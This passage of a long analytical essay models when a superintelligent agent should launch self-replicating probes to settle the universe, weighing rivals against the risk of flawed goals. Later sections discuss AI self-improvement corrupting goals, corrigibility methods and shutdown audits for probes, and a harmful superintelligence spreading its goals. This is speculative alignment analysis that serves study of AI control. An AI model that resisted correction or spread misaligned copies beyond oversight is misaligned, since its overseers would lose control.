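| Three quarters, 75th percentile | 882 million years | 1.7 parts in a billion | 5.9 million years |
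| Half, 25th percentile | 488 million years | 3 parts in a billion | 3.3 million years |
| Three quarters, 25th percentile | 188 million years | 8 parts in a billion | 1.3 million years |
| Half, 1st percentile | 19 million years | about 80 parts in a billion | 130,000 years |
| Three quarters, 1st percentile | 6 million years | 250 parts in a billion | 40,000 years |

Rivals can increase the loss from each year of delay. If the agent's expansion front meets a rival's after 2.226 billion years, the yearly loss is about three times as large as in an empty universe. It is about fifteen times as large if they meet after 488 million years, and about 400 times as large if they meet after 19 million. But these are multiples of a very small number. An agent that expected to meet a rival in 488 million years would still gain by waiting three million years, about ten times as long as our species has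 existed, to remove a single percentage point of risk.

In the example at the start, a thousand years of checking was worthwhile unless the agent lost more than about 9 per cent of the territory by waiting. If T is 488 million years, it loses 0.0003 per cent. If T is only 19 million years, it loses 0.008 per cent, still only about a thousandth of the loss that would justify launching early. For the loss to reach 9 per cent, the fronts would have to meet about 16,000 years after launch. If both civilizations launched in the same year and expanded at half the speed of light, the rival's home would be 16,000 light years away, well inside the Milky Way. The model doesn't apply at that scale, since it treats galaxies as evenly spread through space, but it shows how close a rival must be before a thousand-year delay matters.

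The shortest meeting times in the table are also hard to reconcile with seeing no other civilizations. In the half-light-speed case, more than three quarters of the civilizations Hanson and colleagues include can already see a neighbour when they begin to expand, so an agent that sees nobody should probably expect a somewhat later meeting. If a rival expands visibly at half the speed of light and its light hasn't reached us, it can meet the agent within 19 million years only if it started less than 38 million light years away. That is closer than the nearest large cluster of galaxies, the Virgo cluster (about 50 million light years away).

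This is less reassuring if rivals are very fast. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a rival that started nearly 4 billion light years away could meet the agent just as soon without having appeared in the sky first. A slower rival could also arrive unseen if it hid its activity. So we can't rule out a meeting within 19 million years, but the rival would have to be very near or give almost no warning.

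### How rough the formula is

The formula ignores cosmic expansion. As the universe expands, the fronts cover less ground each year, measured in the present distances between galaxies. The agent's territory is therefore smaller than the formula assumes when the fronts meet, so each year of delay loses a larger share of it. If the fronts meet after 488 million years, the correction is about 2 per cent. If they meet after 2.226 billion years, the yearly loss rises from about 0.67 to about 0.73 parts in a billion, which makes no practical difference.

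The correction matters more for distant rivals. With no rivals, a year of delay moves the outer limit of the agent's territory inwards by the full distance its probes travel in a year. A border with a rival moves inwards by only half as much, because the two sides share the gap. So if rivals would stop the agent more than halfway to its natural limit, it ends up with less territory than it would in an empty universe, but it has less reason to hurry because each year of delay loses it a smaller fraction of that territory.

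By my rough calculation with the standard cosmological model, this happens when the meeting is more than about 12 billion years away. In the sparse universe described earlier, where T is about 9 billion years, the yearly loss is about 0.22 parts in a billion, barely more than with no rivals. If cosmic expansion turned out not to be accelerating, galaxies would no longer move permanently out of reach, and rivals would account for all the territory lost by waiting.

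A larger error comes from assuming that every rival is as close as the nearest one. In other directions the agent may expand much further before it meets a rival, so the formula overstates the loss.

To see by how much, we can take the opposite extreme of a single rival. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* calculates the border between the two civilizations in this case, taking cosmic expansion into account. If both launch at the same time, the border is a flat plane halfway between them. If the rival launches first, the border is a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the later starter and gets narrower as the delay grows.

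Let 2C be the distance between the two homes, 2A the radius of the rival's territory when the agent launches, and R the greatest distance that the agent's probes could ever reach, all measured by the present distances between galaxies. If the fronts meet at all, the agent's final territory is

V = π(C − A) × [3R²(C + A) − (C − A)²(C + A) + 2R³] / 3C

A year of delay raises A by half the distance a front travels in a year and reduces R by the full distance. For a single rival that would otherwise have launched at the same time as the agent and met it after 488 million years, I calculate that each year of delay loses about 1.2 parts in a billion, compared with 3 from the simple formula. The loss is about 0.4 parts in a billion instead of 0.7 for a meeting after 2.226 billion years, and about 26 instead of 80 for a meeting after 19 million years.

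The loss from one rival is larger than we might expect from a neighbour on only one side, because narrowing the bowl cuts off territory far beyond where the fronts first meet. An agent with several neighbours at different distances should lose something between the two estimates, so the simple formula is probably too high by a factor of less than three, which makes the case for hurrying look stronger than it is.

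### When an alien front is already visible

So far, the agent has had to guess where its rivals are. If it could see one, it would know roughly how far away the rival started and when. It would also know that the rival was now closer than it looked, because the rival's front advances while the light from its launch travels to the agent. If the front moves at 90 per cent of the speed of light, it has covered nine tenths of the distance by the time the agent sees it start.

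The same formula gives the amount the agent could still get if it launched immediately. If the rival started 3 billion light years away and both civilizations expand at half the speed of light, the agent gets about 35 per cent of what it could have had alone. It gets about 16 per cent if both expand at three quarters of light speed, and about 6 per cent if both expand at 90 per cent of light speed. If both were slow enough, they would never meet, and the agent would lose nothing.

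Faster technology can therefore leave the agent worse off if both civilizations have it. In the paper's model, once a rival is visible, a higher shared speed limit gives the agent more territory up to about 75 per cent of the speed of light and less beyond that. When the rival is fairly close compared with how far probes can go, the agent's territory is roughly proportional to v³(1 − v), where v is the speed limit as a fraction of the speed of light. As v rises, the first factor grows because faster probes reach more space, and the second shrinks because the rival has a longer lead by the time its light reaches the agent. The product is largest when v is three quarters. This result applies only when both civilizations share the speed limit, not when the agent's probes are faster than its rival's.

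Two visible rivals can be much worse than one. The paper calls a civilization "trapped" if it runs into a border in every direction before reaching the greatest distance its probes could have travelled. An agent with two rivals that each started 3 billion light years away is trapped if everyone expands at more than about 76 per cent of the speed of light when the rivals appear 90 degrees apart in the sky, or about 29 per cent when they are on opposite sides. These are the best cases, because they assume that the agent sees both rivals at the start of their expansion and that no others are hidden behind them.

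The distance to a visible rival has surprisingly little effect on how much territory the agent ends up with. According to the paper, over a wide range of speeds, the agent's territory when the rival started just outside our own supercluster is within a factor of about two of what it would be if the rival had started 8 billion light years away, about as far as anyone is likely to see one. But distance has a large effect on how much territory the agent loses by delaying further. If the fronts move at 90 per cent of the speed of light, a year's delay loses the agent about 3 parts in a billion of its eventual territory when the rival started 3 billion light years away, and about 36 parts in a billion when it started 250 million light years away. The loss is faster with a nearby rival because its front is already close to the agent's home when it first becomes visible.

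Even seeing a rival would not require the agent to launch within centuries. If it saw a single rival 3 billion light years away, expanding at 99 per cent of the speed of light, it could hope for less than one per cent of the territory it would have had alone. It would lose about 33 parts in a billion of that remainder each year it waited, so removing one percentage point of risk would still be worth a delay of about 300,000 years.

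## Choosing between an earlier launch and faster probes

An agent that wants to reach a distant galaxy before its rivals can launch its probes sooner or build probes that travel faster. We call both of these "speed", but they pull in opposite directions, because faster probes take research and research takes time. A probe that leaves after w years and covers a distance L at speed v arrives after

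w + L/v

years. Launching a year earlier brings the arrival forward by one year, however far the probe is going. A faster probe saves a little time on every light year, so the saving grows with distance. Crossing a billion light years at half the speed of light takes 2 billion years. At 51 per cent of the speed of light it takes 39 million years less, and the agent could not save that much by hurrying its launch unless it had meant to wait at least 39 million years.

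### The wait calculation

The same trade-off arises for trips to nearby stars. Whenever a probe sets off, a later one will reach the destination sooner and with more modern equipment, according to an idea that *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) calls the "incessant obsolescence postulate". If this were always true, nobody should ever leave. Andrew Kennedy showed in 2006 that it eventually stops being true, by finding the launch date that gives the earliest arrival. In Kennedy's main example, top speeds grow by 1.4 per cent a year, and waiting and then travelling to Barnard's star, six light years away, takes at least 712 years in total.

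Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, repeats the calculation with a faster rate of progress. Between a steam locomotive of 1804 and the Voyager 1 spacecraft, top speeds doubled about every 15 years. If that rate continued, a crew facing a 100-year journey should wait 33 years and would arrive 55 years from now. But if the journey already took less than about 22 years, they should leave at once, because no later craft would arrive sooner.

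Waiting another year makes a probe arrive earlier if the percentage gain in speed is greater than one year as a percentage of the journey time. On a 22-year journey, the speed has to grow by more than 4.6 per cent a year. On a billion-year journey, growth of one part in a billion a year is enough, so waiting would still bring the arrival forward if the top speed took 600 million years to double.

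Sandberg puts the rule in a form that suits a race. Suppose one group launches now at speed v₁ and another waits d years and launches at a higher speed v₂. The second group arrives first if

L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

Over a billion light years, a probe travelling near the speed of light can make up for a year's delay by going one part in a billion faster. The same proportional gain makes up for a longer delay with slower probes, because their trips take longer. The table shows the longest delay that one extra percentage point of light speed would make up for. It ignores cosmic expansion, which matters only for the last row.

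| Distance | From 50 to 51 per cent | From 80 to 81 per cent | From 98 to 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 light years | 8 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| 2.5 million light years (the nearest large galaxy) | 98,000 years | 39,000 years | 26,000 years |
| 100 million light years | 3.9 million years | 1.5 million years | 1.0 million years |
| 1 billion light years | 39 million years | 15 million years | 10 million years |

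Olson, in *Capturing the cosmos*, uses nearly the same case as the second row to show how little a head start helps. If your probes travel at half the speed of light and a competitor's are one percentage point faster, the competitor reaches the nearest large galaxy about 100,000 years before you. That may be long enough to take all of it, and a head start of a decade or a thousand years makes no difference. The gap widens with distance, until every galaxy your probes reach is already full.

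Olson discusses rival groups on Earth, which would have good reason to sabotage each other before anyone launched. A singleton has no such rivals. But the same arithmetic applies to alien rivals, since whoever reaches a galaxy first gets it, and the launch date matters only because it affects the arrival date.

Research cannot raise probe speeds indefinitely. A probe already moving at 99 per cent of the speed of light can gain at most one more percentage point, which would save about 10 million years per billion light years of travel. Once the agent's probes are as fast as physics and engineering allow, further delay is worthwhile only if the added safety outweighs the disadvantage of launching later.

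### Why braking sets the speed

Armstrong and Sandberg show how close to that limit an agent could get using fairly ordinary physics. In their design, the agent takes Mercury apart over about 31 years and turns it into a swarm of solar collectors, which power electromagnetic guns or lasers that launch the probes. The launchers stay at home, so a probe needs no fuel to get up to speed, but it does need fuel to slow down. Otherwise it would pass straight through its target galaxy. The mass of fuel required rises exponentially with the speed the probe has to shed.

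Each kind of engine has a practical speed limit, because the starting mass needed for braking rises steeply with speed. A 30-gram replicator that brakes from half the speed of light with a fission rocket needs a starting mass of 31 tons. From 80 per cent of the speed of light, it would need 32 million tons with fission, but only about 14 tons with fusion. From 99 per cent, it would need more than a billion tons with fusion, but only about 3 kilograms with antimatter. The table uses the paper's rounded probe masses and counts only bright galaxies.

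| Braking engine | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of probe | Galaxies within reach | Solar output needed for the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50 per cent | 35 tons | 116 million | about 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80 per cent | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99 per cent | 5 kilograms | 4.13 billion | about 2 hours 20 minutes |

The six-hour figure is therefore for the case that needs the most energy of the three. With the 500-ton replicator, the launches would take between 938 and 11,400 years of the sun's output, which is still short compared with most of the delays in the earlier table.

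Switching from fission to antimatter probes multiplies the number of reachable galaxies by about 36, while waiting a million years in an empty universe puts only about 0.02 per cent of them out of reach. An agent that could build fission probes today and antimatter probes in a million years should clearly wait. It might not even need antimatter, since a probe could brake against the magnetic field of its target galaxy. Cosmic expansion would also slow probes bound for the most distant galaxies relative to the matter around them, so some could arrive needing almost no braking.

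### Armstrong's advice once there are rivals

These numbers are the basis of Armstrong's advice to take your time and then go very fast. He says that even a million years spent gaining an extra 0.1 per cent of speed would be worthwhile. That is true in an empty universe, where such a gain is worth a delay of some 40 million years, because each one per cent increase in speed between 80 and 99 per cent of the speed of light brings roughly 8 per cent more galaxies within reach.

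The commenters who objected that competitors would launch first worried that whoever took the space around an agent could block its probes or stop it from launching at all. Even friendly neighbours might prefer to copy its fast probes and settle most of the universe themselves. This is a serious problem for rival groups in one solar system. Alien rivals could do these things only if their front reached the agent's home while it was still doing research, which would take a delay of twice the meeting time T, by the formula in the previous section.

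Long before that, though, rivals reduce what a gain in speed is worth. Suppose they surround the agent at equal distances and everyone starts with the same speed. If the agent alone becomes faster by a small fraction e, its borders move outwards by about e/2, because the rivals' fronts are also moving, and its territory grows by about 1.5e. A year's delay loses 1.5/T of the territory. The two balance when the delay is

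e × T

If T is 488 million years, an extra 0.1 per cent of speed justifies a delay of at most 488,000 years. Armstrong's million-year wait would then be a mistake, since it is worthwhile only if T is more than a billion years. The objection has some force, because rivals can reduce the acceptable wait from tens of millions of years to less than one million. But half a million years is still a very long time to wait for such a small improvement, and an agent that stood to gain a whole percentage point should wait much longer.

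The rivals may be improving their probes too. If everyone eventually reaches the same top speed, faster probes give the agent no lasting advantage, but it would be slower than everyone else if it stopped improving them early. If a front moving at 95 per cent of the speed of light starts a million years before one moving at 99 per cent, the slower front stays ahead for only about 23 million light years. A sphere of that radius contains less than a hundred-millionth of the volume that the faster probes could reach.

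Armstrong's commenters suggested that an agent could send slow probes now and faster ones later, which would combine the advantages of both if only arrival times mattered. But if the early probes have a serious flaw in their goals, launching them exposes the agent to all of that risk immediately, in return for a few nearby galaxies that it would probably have reached first anyway.

### Gathering resources nearby first

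Sandberg describes a more promising way to combine an early start with high speed. A group first expands a short distance, collects matter and energy, and uses them to launch much faster probes at distant targets. This "near-far" strategy can let a weaker group beat a stronger one.

In his example, two groups in the same solar system race to a destination 200 light years away. The first has 80 per cent of the system's resources and launches immediately at 83 per cent of the speed of light, arriving in 240 years. If the second also launched immediately, it would reach only 55 per cent of the speed of light and take 361 years. But if it first gathers resources by settling nearby space, it can launch faster and arrive 214 years after the start. The example assumes that each cubic light year of that space holds 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources. The second group wins only if it gathers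 for between 7 and 40 years.

The first group could have avoided this by sending some fast probes to the same nearby sites. A group can also lose the advantage if it takes too long to turn what it has gathered into launching power. The strategy works better over longer distances, because a local expansion lasting decades is short compared with a journey of millions of years. Sandberg thinks it makes sense even without a competitor.

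A probe can also extend its range in mid-journey by stopping to refuel and accelerating again, because cosmic expansion gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. By Armstrong's calculations for the same paper, a probe launched at half the speed of light travels 86 per cent farther if it stops every billion years than if it never stops, so it can reach more than six times the volume. More frequent stops add almost nothing. For a probe launched at 80 per cent of the speed of light, the gain in distance is 60 per cent.

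The near step would require a cautious singleton to release self-copying machines before the final design is ready, a drawback that Sandberg's race leaves out. But if something went wrong within 20 light years of home, the agent could learn of it within 20 years and might be able to respond, whereas news of a failure in another large galaxy would take millions of years to arrive. A nearby expansion could therefore test the design, provided the agent could contain a bad copy before that copy launched probes of its own.

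### Where to aim when there are rivals

Rivals also affect which targets are worth racing for. The nearest galaxies are safe but few. There are far more at great distances, but others will probably have taken them before the agent's probes arrive. Sandberg finds that the best distance to concentrate on is of the order of

λ^(−1/3)

where λ is the density of rival civilizations. (He defines λ as a rate per volume of space and time, but his formulas use it as a number per volume of space.) If there is one rival for every cube of space a billion light years on a side, this distance is about a billion light years. The nearest rival would then typically be about 550 million light years away, with a border halfway between the two homes if both started together, so the formula is only a rough guide.

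An agent that has no idea how large λ is should spread its effort across a wide range of distances. If every order of magnitude for λ seems equally likely, Sandberg's method gives equal weight to every tenfold range of distance, so targets between 10 million and 100 million light years away deserve as much effort as those between 100 million and 1 billion.

If rivals are common, the agent should be willing to spend less time making its probes faster, because its worthwhile targets are nearer and a given gain in speed saves less travel time. Going from 98 to 99 per cent of the speed of light is worth a wait of about a million years for targets 100 million light years away, compared with about 10 million years for targets a billion light years away. An agent that could make this improvement within a few thousand years should still wait for it.

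### How speed endangers a probe

At these speeds, a speck of dust can hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive an explosion of 800 kilojoules and repair lesser damage. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram delivers that much energy. At half the speed of light, the grain would have to be about 40 times as heavy, and heavier grains are much rarer.

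The chance that a probe gets through without a fatal collision is

e^(−σLρ)

where σ is the area of its front, L the distance, and ρ the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. Armstrong and Sandberg pack their probe behind a front of one square centimetre. At 50 or 80 per cent of the speed of light, it has a better than even chance of arriving. At 99 per cent, on the longest journeys, the chance is only about 3 per cent, so they send 40 probes to each galaxy.

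They describe 40 probes per galaxy as enough to guarantee that one arrives, but by their formula there is about a one in four chance that all 40 sent to one of the most distant galaxies would be lost. Reducing that to one in a hundred would take about 140 probes. Sending 140 to every galaxy would still use about eight hours of the sun's output.

The main danger is that the dust estimate could be wrong. The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the number of dangerous grains, so ten times as many grains would raise the number needed for each of the most distant galaxies from about 30 to several hundred trillion. Sandberg calls the effect roughly binary, because a few spare probes are enough up to a certain distance or speed, beyond which no reasonable number would be. Armstrong and Sandberg consider the dust estimate and the efficiency of the rockets the two weakest parts of their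 design.

Heavier probes can survive harder impacts. Sandberg's upper limit, set by the strength of the bonds in diamond, implies that a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram would shatter a 30-gram probe at speeds above about 13 per cent of the speed of light. A 5-kilogram probe could survive the same grain at up to about 91 per cent. But the shielding has to be accelerated too, and unless the probe sheds it before arrival, stopping it takes extra fuel.

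Gas is also a problem, because a fast probe meets it as a beam of high-energy protons. Within a galaxy, at 94 per cent of the speed of light, the beam would deliver about 150 kilowatts to each square metre of the probe's front. Long, thin probes withstand this much better than cubes because they have a small front and a large surface from which to lose heat. In *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (2015), Yurtsever and Wilkinson put the safe speed within a galaxy at about two thirds of the speed of light, above which colliding protons start to create new particles. The space between galaxies holds far less matter than the space between stars, and drag from the microwave radiation that fills it is negligible until a probe is extremely close to the speed of light. Because of this difference in matter, Armstrong and Sandberg think it may not be feasible to launch the probes directly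 from the solar system. A few staging points roughly ten thousand light years outside the Milky Way would solve this and add little time on a cosmic scale.

Much of this is extrapolation. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016) calculated that on a trip to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, dust would melt a craft's surface and leave many craters. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) still relies on estimates of damage at 5 to 50 per cent of the speed of light, in which graphite withstands some kinds of bombardment better than quartz. According to *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020), nobody has a theory of what happens when a grain hits a solid at nearly the speed of light, and it is unclear whether a craft could be protected without a thick, heavy shield. A superintelligence could presumably find out by experiment,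 which is one more reason to do research before launching.

Faster probes also leave less time to correct mistakes. If the agent discovers a mistake after the launch, it could send a correction by radio or laser. The signal would reach the destination before the probe if it were sent within L × (1/v − 1/c) years of the launch, where c is the speed of light. This is Sandberg's rule with the signal as the faster traveller. For the nearest large galaxy, the agent would have 2.5 million years if the probes travelled at half the speed of light, but only about 25,000 if they travelled at 99 per cent. Even 25,000 years is a long time in which to find a mistake. However, a small dormant probe might not be able to pick up the signal, and the signal will be useless if the mistake makes the probe reject corrections.

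### Why a lost probe is not a ruined project

Competition can push groups to send probes faster than is safe. Sandberg points out that once everyone is at the speed limit, nobody can gain by going faster, and each launch becomes a gamble that your own probe arrives first or that the competitor's fails on the way. Groups may then deliberately launch probes that are quite likely to fail. He compares such probes to lottery tickets, and a group with few resources may have no better way to win anything.

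An agent can easily tolerate losing most of its probes, so accepting that risk is not necessarily the recklessness that rivals are supposed to cause. Suppose it sends 200 probes to a galaxy and each has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed on the way. If the losses are independent, the chance that all of them fail is less than one in 25,000. The sender needs only one to arrive, since that one can build the rest. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) notes that the expansion continues as long as probes copy themselves faster than they fail. Olson likewise thinks small, cheap and fallible probes would be enough. Human passengers would make such losses much harder to accept. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* contrasts crewed ships, which would need to go more slowly for safety, with uncrewed probes, which an actor could send by the hundred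 without worrying about losing some.

Sending more probes does not protect against a flaw they all share. If the design has a 10 per cent chance of containing a disastrous goal, that chance is the same for 200 probes as for 200 million, and the larger fleet spreads the disaster further. The failure risk p in the estimate is the risk of such a shared flaw. The risk of losing individual probes affects only how many the agent should send.

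All the probes might also share a mistake that merely destroys them, such as a bad estimate of the dust. That would be a serious setback, but the agent would still have the sun and could try again. It might not find out until about 5 million years after the launch, when the first reports from the nearest large galaxy failed to arrive. If T had been 488 million years, the agent would lose about 1.5 per cent of its territory by starting again then.

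A probe that arrives damaged but still working is more dangerous than one that never arrives. Radiation might corrupt its instructions in flight, and the probe would then pass the errors on to its copies. *SETI in 2022* (2024), a review of research on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, describes an argument that a highly successful mutant would replace the probes it came from and keep growing exponentially. This is a reason to think probes could fill a galaxy, but the agent that sent them could lose control of that galaxy to the mutants.

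The agent could guard against this by giving each probe several copies of its instructions and having it shut down if it cannot reconstruct the original. More probes would then fail, but an uncontrolled copy would become far less likely. The checks would add only a little weight, but for a small fusion probe travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light, each extra gram of payload needs nearly half a ton of additional launch mass. An agent determined to launch the lightest and fastest probes possible might be tempted to leave out some of the checks.

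## Setting the waiting time against the risk of haste

How long the agent should spend on checks depends on what could go wrong. It might change itself for the worse before the launch, send out probes with the wrong goals, or cause a physical disaster while looking for better technology. More time can reduce all these risks, but only if the agent uses it well.

### Mistakes that preparation could prevent

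An agent that planned to settle the universe would probably want to improve itself first, and any improvement could change its goals. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI considering this step has its own alignment problem, because it has to make a more capable system pursue the goals it intends. An AI might become able to improve itself before it could recognise the danger, though Salib thinks these abilities are much more likely to emerge in a safer order. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* concludes that an agent that cannot guarantee its successor's goals should not improve itself.

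Waiting helps here because the agent can work on the problem without changing itself. Ideally it would prove that each change was safe. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. According to *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), when existing self-improving systems lack such proofs, they rely on test results, and tests can miss anything that nobody thought to test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the formal results on preserving goals hold only for idealized agents under certain conditions. It is still unknown whether safeguards would last through a long series of updates.

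A long wait could even add to the danger if the agent kept changing itself. When it alters the part of itself that chooses later changes, it must recheck its earlier guarantees. If it made a thousand changes, each with a one in a million chance of corrupting its goals, the total risk would be about one in a thousand. It would be safer to make a few changes, check them thoroughly and then stop.

A flaw in the probes' goals would be harder to fix. As Olson says, changing your mind after the launch is no good. If the probes are fast, messages from seven out of eight of the galaxies they eventually reach will never get home, so the agent would not learn what had happened there. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that unrestrained self-replicating probes could become a dangerous infection of the galaxy. Ivliev accepts the warning but thinks it rules out only unlimited copying. His probes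 would make a small number of copies, audit themselves locally and shut down under set conditions, and the sender could order any of them to stop. Stop orders would work among nearby stars, but an order to a galaxy 100 million light years away would take 100 million years to arrive, so distant probes would have to rely on the local audits.

The agent could also build probes that accept corrections. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to rewrite a goal so that an AI pursuing it has no reason to resist updates. The new goal scores each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the AI refused all updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. Until an update arrives, the AI behaves as it would have under the original goal. A self-copying probe would need the recursive version, which also covers any agents the AI creates. The paper's examples are small simulated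 worlds, such as one in which an agent can press buttons that disable its shutdown signals. Showing that the method still works after billions of generations of copying would take much more work, but the agent would have time to do it before launching.

(None of this checking would protect humans from a superintelligence with harmful goals. The failure risk p measures the danger to the agent's own project, and such an agent would carefully make sure that its probes were just as harmful as it was.)

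The most destructive mistake would be to trigger vacuum decay. Empty space may be metastable, meaning that a strong enough disturbance would create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that grew at nearly the speed of light and destroyed everything in its path. In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, whether this can happen depends largely on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) puts the upper limit for a completely stable vacuum at a top-quark mass of about 171.5 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit of particle mass). Two of the mass values it compares are within about one standard deviation of that limit, and a third is about 2.6 standard deviations above it. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) uses a mass of 172.4 GeV, give or take 0.7, and also finds that current measurements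 cannot rule out stability. Even a metastable vacuum should last far longer than the present age of the universe if left alone.

The calculation may not mean much, because it extends the Standard Model to energies far beyond any tested by experiment. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed 105 specialists and received 20 responses. The average estimate of the probability that the vacuum is metastable was 45.6 per cent, but seven people gave 70 per cent or more, seven gave 10 per cent or less, and the other six said 50 per cent, often to indicate that nobody could know.

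Survey respondents also estimated the probability that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger decay if the vacuum were metastable. Eleven said there was no chance, and five put the probability at 90 per cent or more. The paper gives an average of 18.8 per cent, though the individual answers it describes would average at least 25 per cent. The five argued that a sufficiently determined civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow. Four of the eleven thought that if anything could trigger decay, natural processes would already have done so.

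The best-known version of that last argument uses cosmic rays, fast particles from space that collide with one another and with other matter. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* applies it to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator in New York State. Cosmic rays have collided at similar energies so many times that the chance that one such collision between iron nuclei triggers decay must be below 2 × 10^−36.

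Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out a gap in this reasoning. Nobody could survive decay to observe it, so our survival is weak evidence that it is rare. They instead use the date when the Earth formed. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that such catastrophes strike any given place less than once per 1.1 billion years. Since natural collisions are at least a thousand times more frequent than those in the accelerator, they put the accelerator's risk below one in a trillion per year.

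These limits apply only to events that also happen in nature. Some physicists surveyed by Stone and colleagues thought that decay might require artificial black holes or an accelerator as large as the sun, which a superintelligence might build. Waiting would let it improve the theory and measure the top quark more precisely before trying anything so extreme. It could also avoid the risk by not doing the experiment. If its probes already travelled close to the speed of light, new physics could make them only slightly faster, which hardly seems worth a chance of destroying everything within reach.

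### When to stop waiting

We can combine the risks that preparation reduces into a single figure, p, and ask when the agent should stop preparing. The rule below is a simple model, not a published result. It assumes, as before, that the risk falls exponentially at a rate set by the safety time k, so that p = p₀e^(−t/k) after t years of preparation.

Another year of preparation raises the chance of success by p/k. As a proportion of the current chance of success, 1 − p, the gain is p/(k(1 − p)). The same year removes a fraction r of the territory. The agent should keep preparing while the gain is larger than the loss, and launch when they are equal:

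p/(1 − p) = k × r

When the risk is small, 1 − p is almost 1, so the agent should launch once the remaining risk has fallen to about k × r. It reaches that point after

t = k × ln(p₀/(k × r))

years. If the starting risk is already below k × r, it should launch at once.

Suppose p₀ is 10 per cent and k is 1,000 years. If the agent expects to meet rivals after 488 million years, r is about 3.1 parts in a billion. It should spend about 10,400 years preparing and launch with a remaining risk of about 3 in a million. With no rivals, r is about 0.2 parts in a billion, and the agent should spend 13,100 years preparing and accept a risk of 2 in 10 million. Expecting rivals makes it launch 2,700 years earlier with 15 times the risk, but the risk is still tiny.

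The table gives the risk at launch and the length of the wait for longer safety times and a nearer rival.

| Safety time k | No rivals | Fronts meet after 488 million years | Fronts meet after 19 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 2 in 10 million, after 13,100 years | 3 in a million, after 10,400 years | 8 in 100,000, after 7,100 years |
| 1 million years | 0.02 per cent, after 6.2 million years | 0.3 per cent, after 3.5 million years | 7 per cent, after 300,000 years |
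| 10 million years | 0.2 per cent, after 39 million years | 3 per cent, after 12 million years | 10 per cent, launch at once |

Rivals lead the agent to accept a serious risk only when safety comes very slowly or a rival is very near. The accepted risk exceeds one per cent only if k is more than about T/150, which is 3.3 million years if T is 488 million years and about 130,000 years if T is 19 million. An agent that starts with a 10 per cent risk should skip further preparation altogether only if k is more than about 7 per cent of T.

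A superintelligence would probably not need millions of years to cut its risk by a factor of 2.7 if it could do the work by thinking, writing proofs and running simulations. It might need that long if it had to watch the probes operate in another galaxy, since the first report from the nearest large galaxy would arrive about 5 million years after launch. Results from a trial in a distant part of the Milky Way could arrive within a few hundred thousand years. The case for haste is therefore strongest if only slow tests in the real world can reveal the flaws that matter.

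The starting risk affects how long the agent should wait but not how much risk it should accept at launch. With k at 1,000 years, starting from a risk of 50 per cent instead of 10 adds only about 1,600 years to the wait. Any risk that waiting cannot reduce has almost no effect on the best launch date, because the agent faces it whenever it launches.

Real progress on safety might slow as the easy flaws run out. Suppose the risk starts at 10 per cent, the first halving takes 1,000 years, and each later halving takes twice as long as the one before. An agent that expects to meet rivals after 488 million years should then wait about 180,000 years and accept a risk of about 0.06 per cent. With no rivals, it should wait about 700,000 years and accept about 0.014 per cent. Slower progress makes the agent wait much longer in both cases, and expecting rivals raises the risk it accepts only about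 fourfold.

An agent that is unsure of these numbers should lean towards waiting. In the example where the best wait is 10,400 years, waiting twice as long would lose it another 0.003 per cent of its expected territory. Launching after half that time would leave a risk of about 0.055 per cent, so the loss from launching too early is nearly 20 times the loss from launching too late.

A risk as low as 3 in a million is also hard to confirm. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the agent's checks miss some kind of flaw, that chance matters far more than any risk the checks can measure. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) examines how to handle such small estimates, using particle accelerators as its main example. The superintelligence could usefully respond by looking for new ways to check, which again takes time. Once it had run out of new ways, the remaining doubt would no longer be a reason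 to wait.

### When waiting is itself dangerous

So far, waiting has cost the agent only territory. But a disaster might destroy it while it was still preparing. If h is the yearly chance of a disaster that it could have escaped by expanding, then each year of waiting loses a fraction r + h of what it expects to get, and it should launch when the remaining risk is about

k × (r + h)

Tegmark and Bostrom's upper limit on the rate of natural catastrophes is about 0.9 parts in a billion per year, similar in size to r. If h were that large, an agent with no rivals should accept more than five times as much risk as before, and an agent that expected to meet rivals after 488 million years should accept about 30 per cent more. The true h from natural causes is probably much lower, because the limit covers anything that would sterilize a planet, and a superintelligence spread across the solar system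 could survive most of those events.

The agent's own failures may be a greater danger than rivals. Suppose each year of waiting carried a one in a million chance that its goals became corrupted or that an accident destroyed it. With k at 1,000 years, it should then launch after about 4,600 years and accept a risk of 0.1 per cent. Expecting to meet rivals after 488 million years would raise the accepted risk only to about 0.1003 per cent. The agent would therefore have good reason to hurry even if it knew it was alone.

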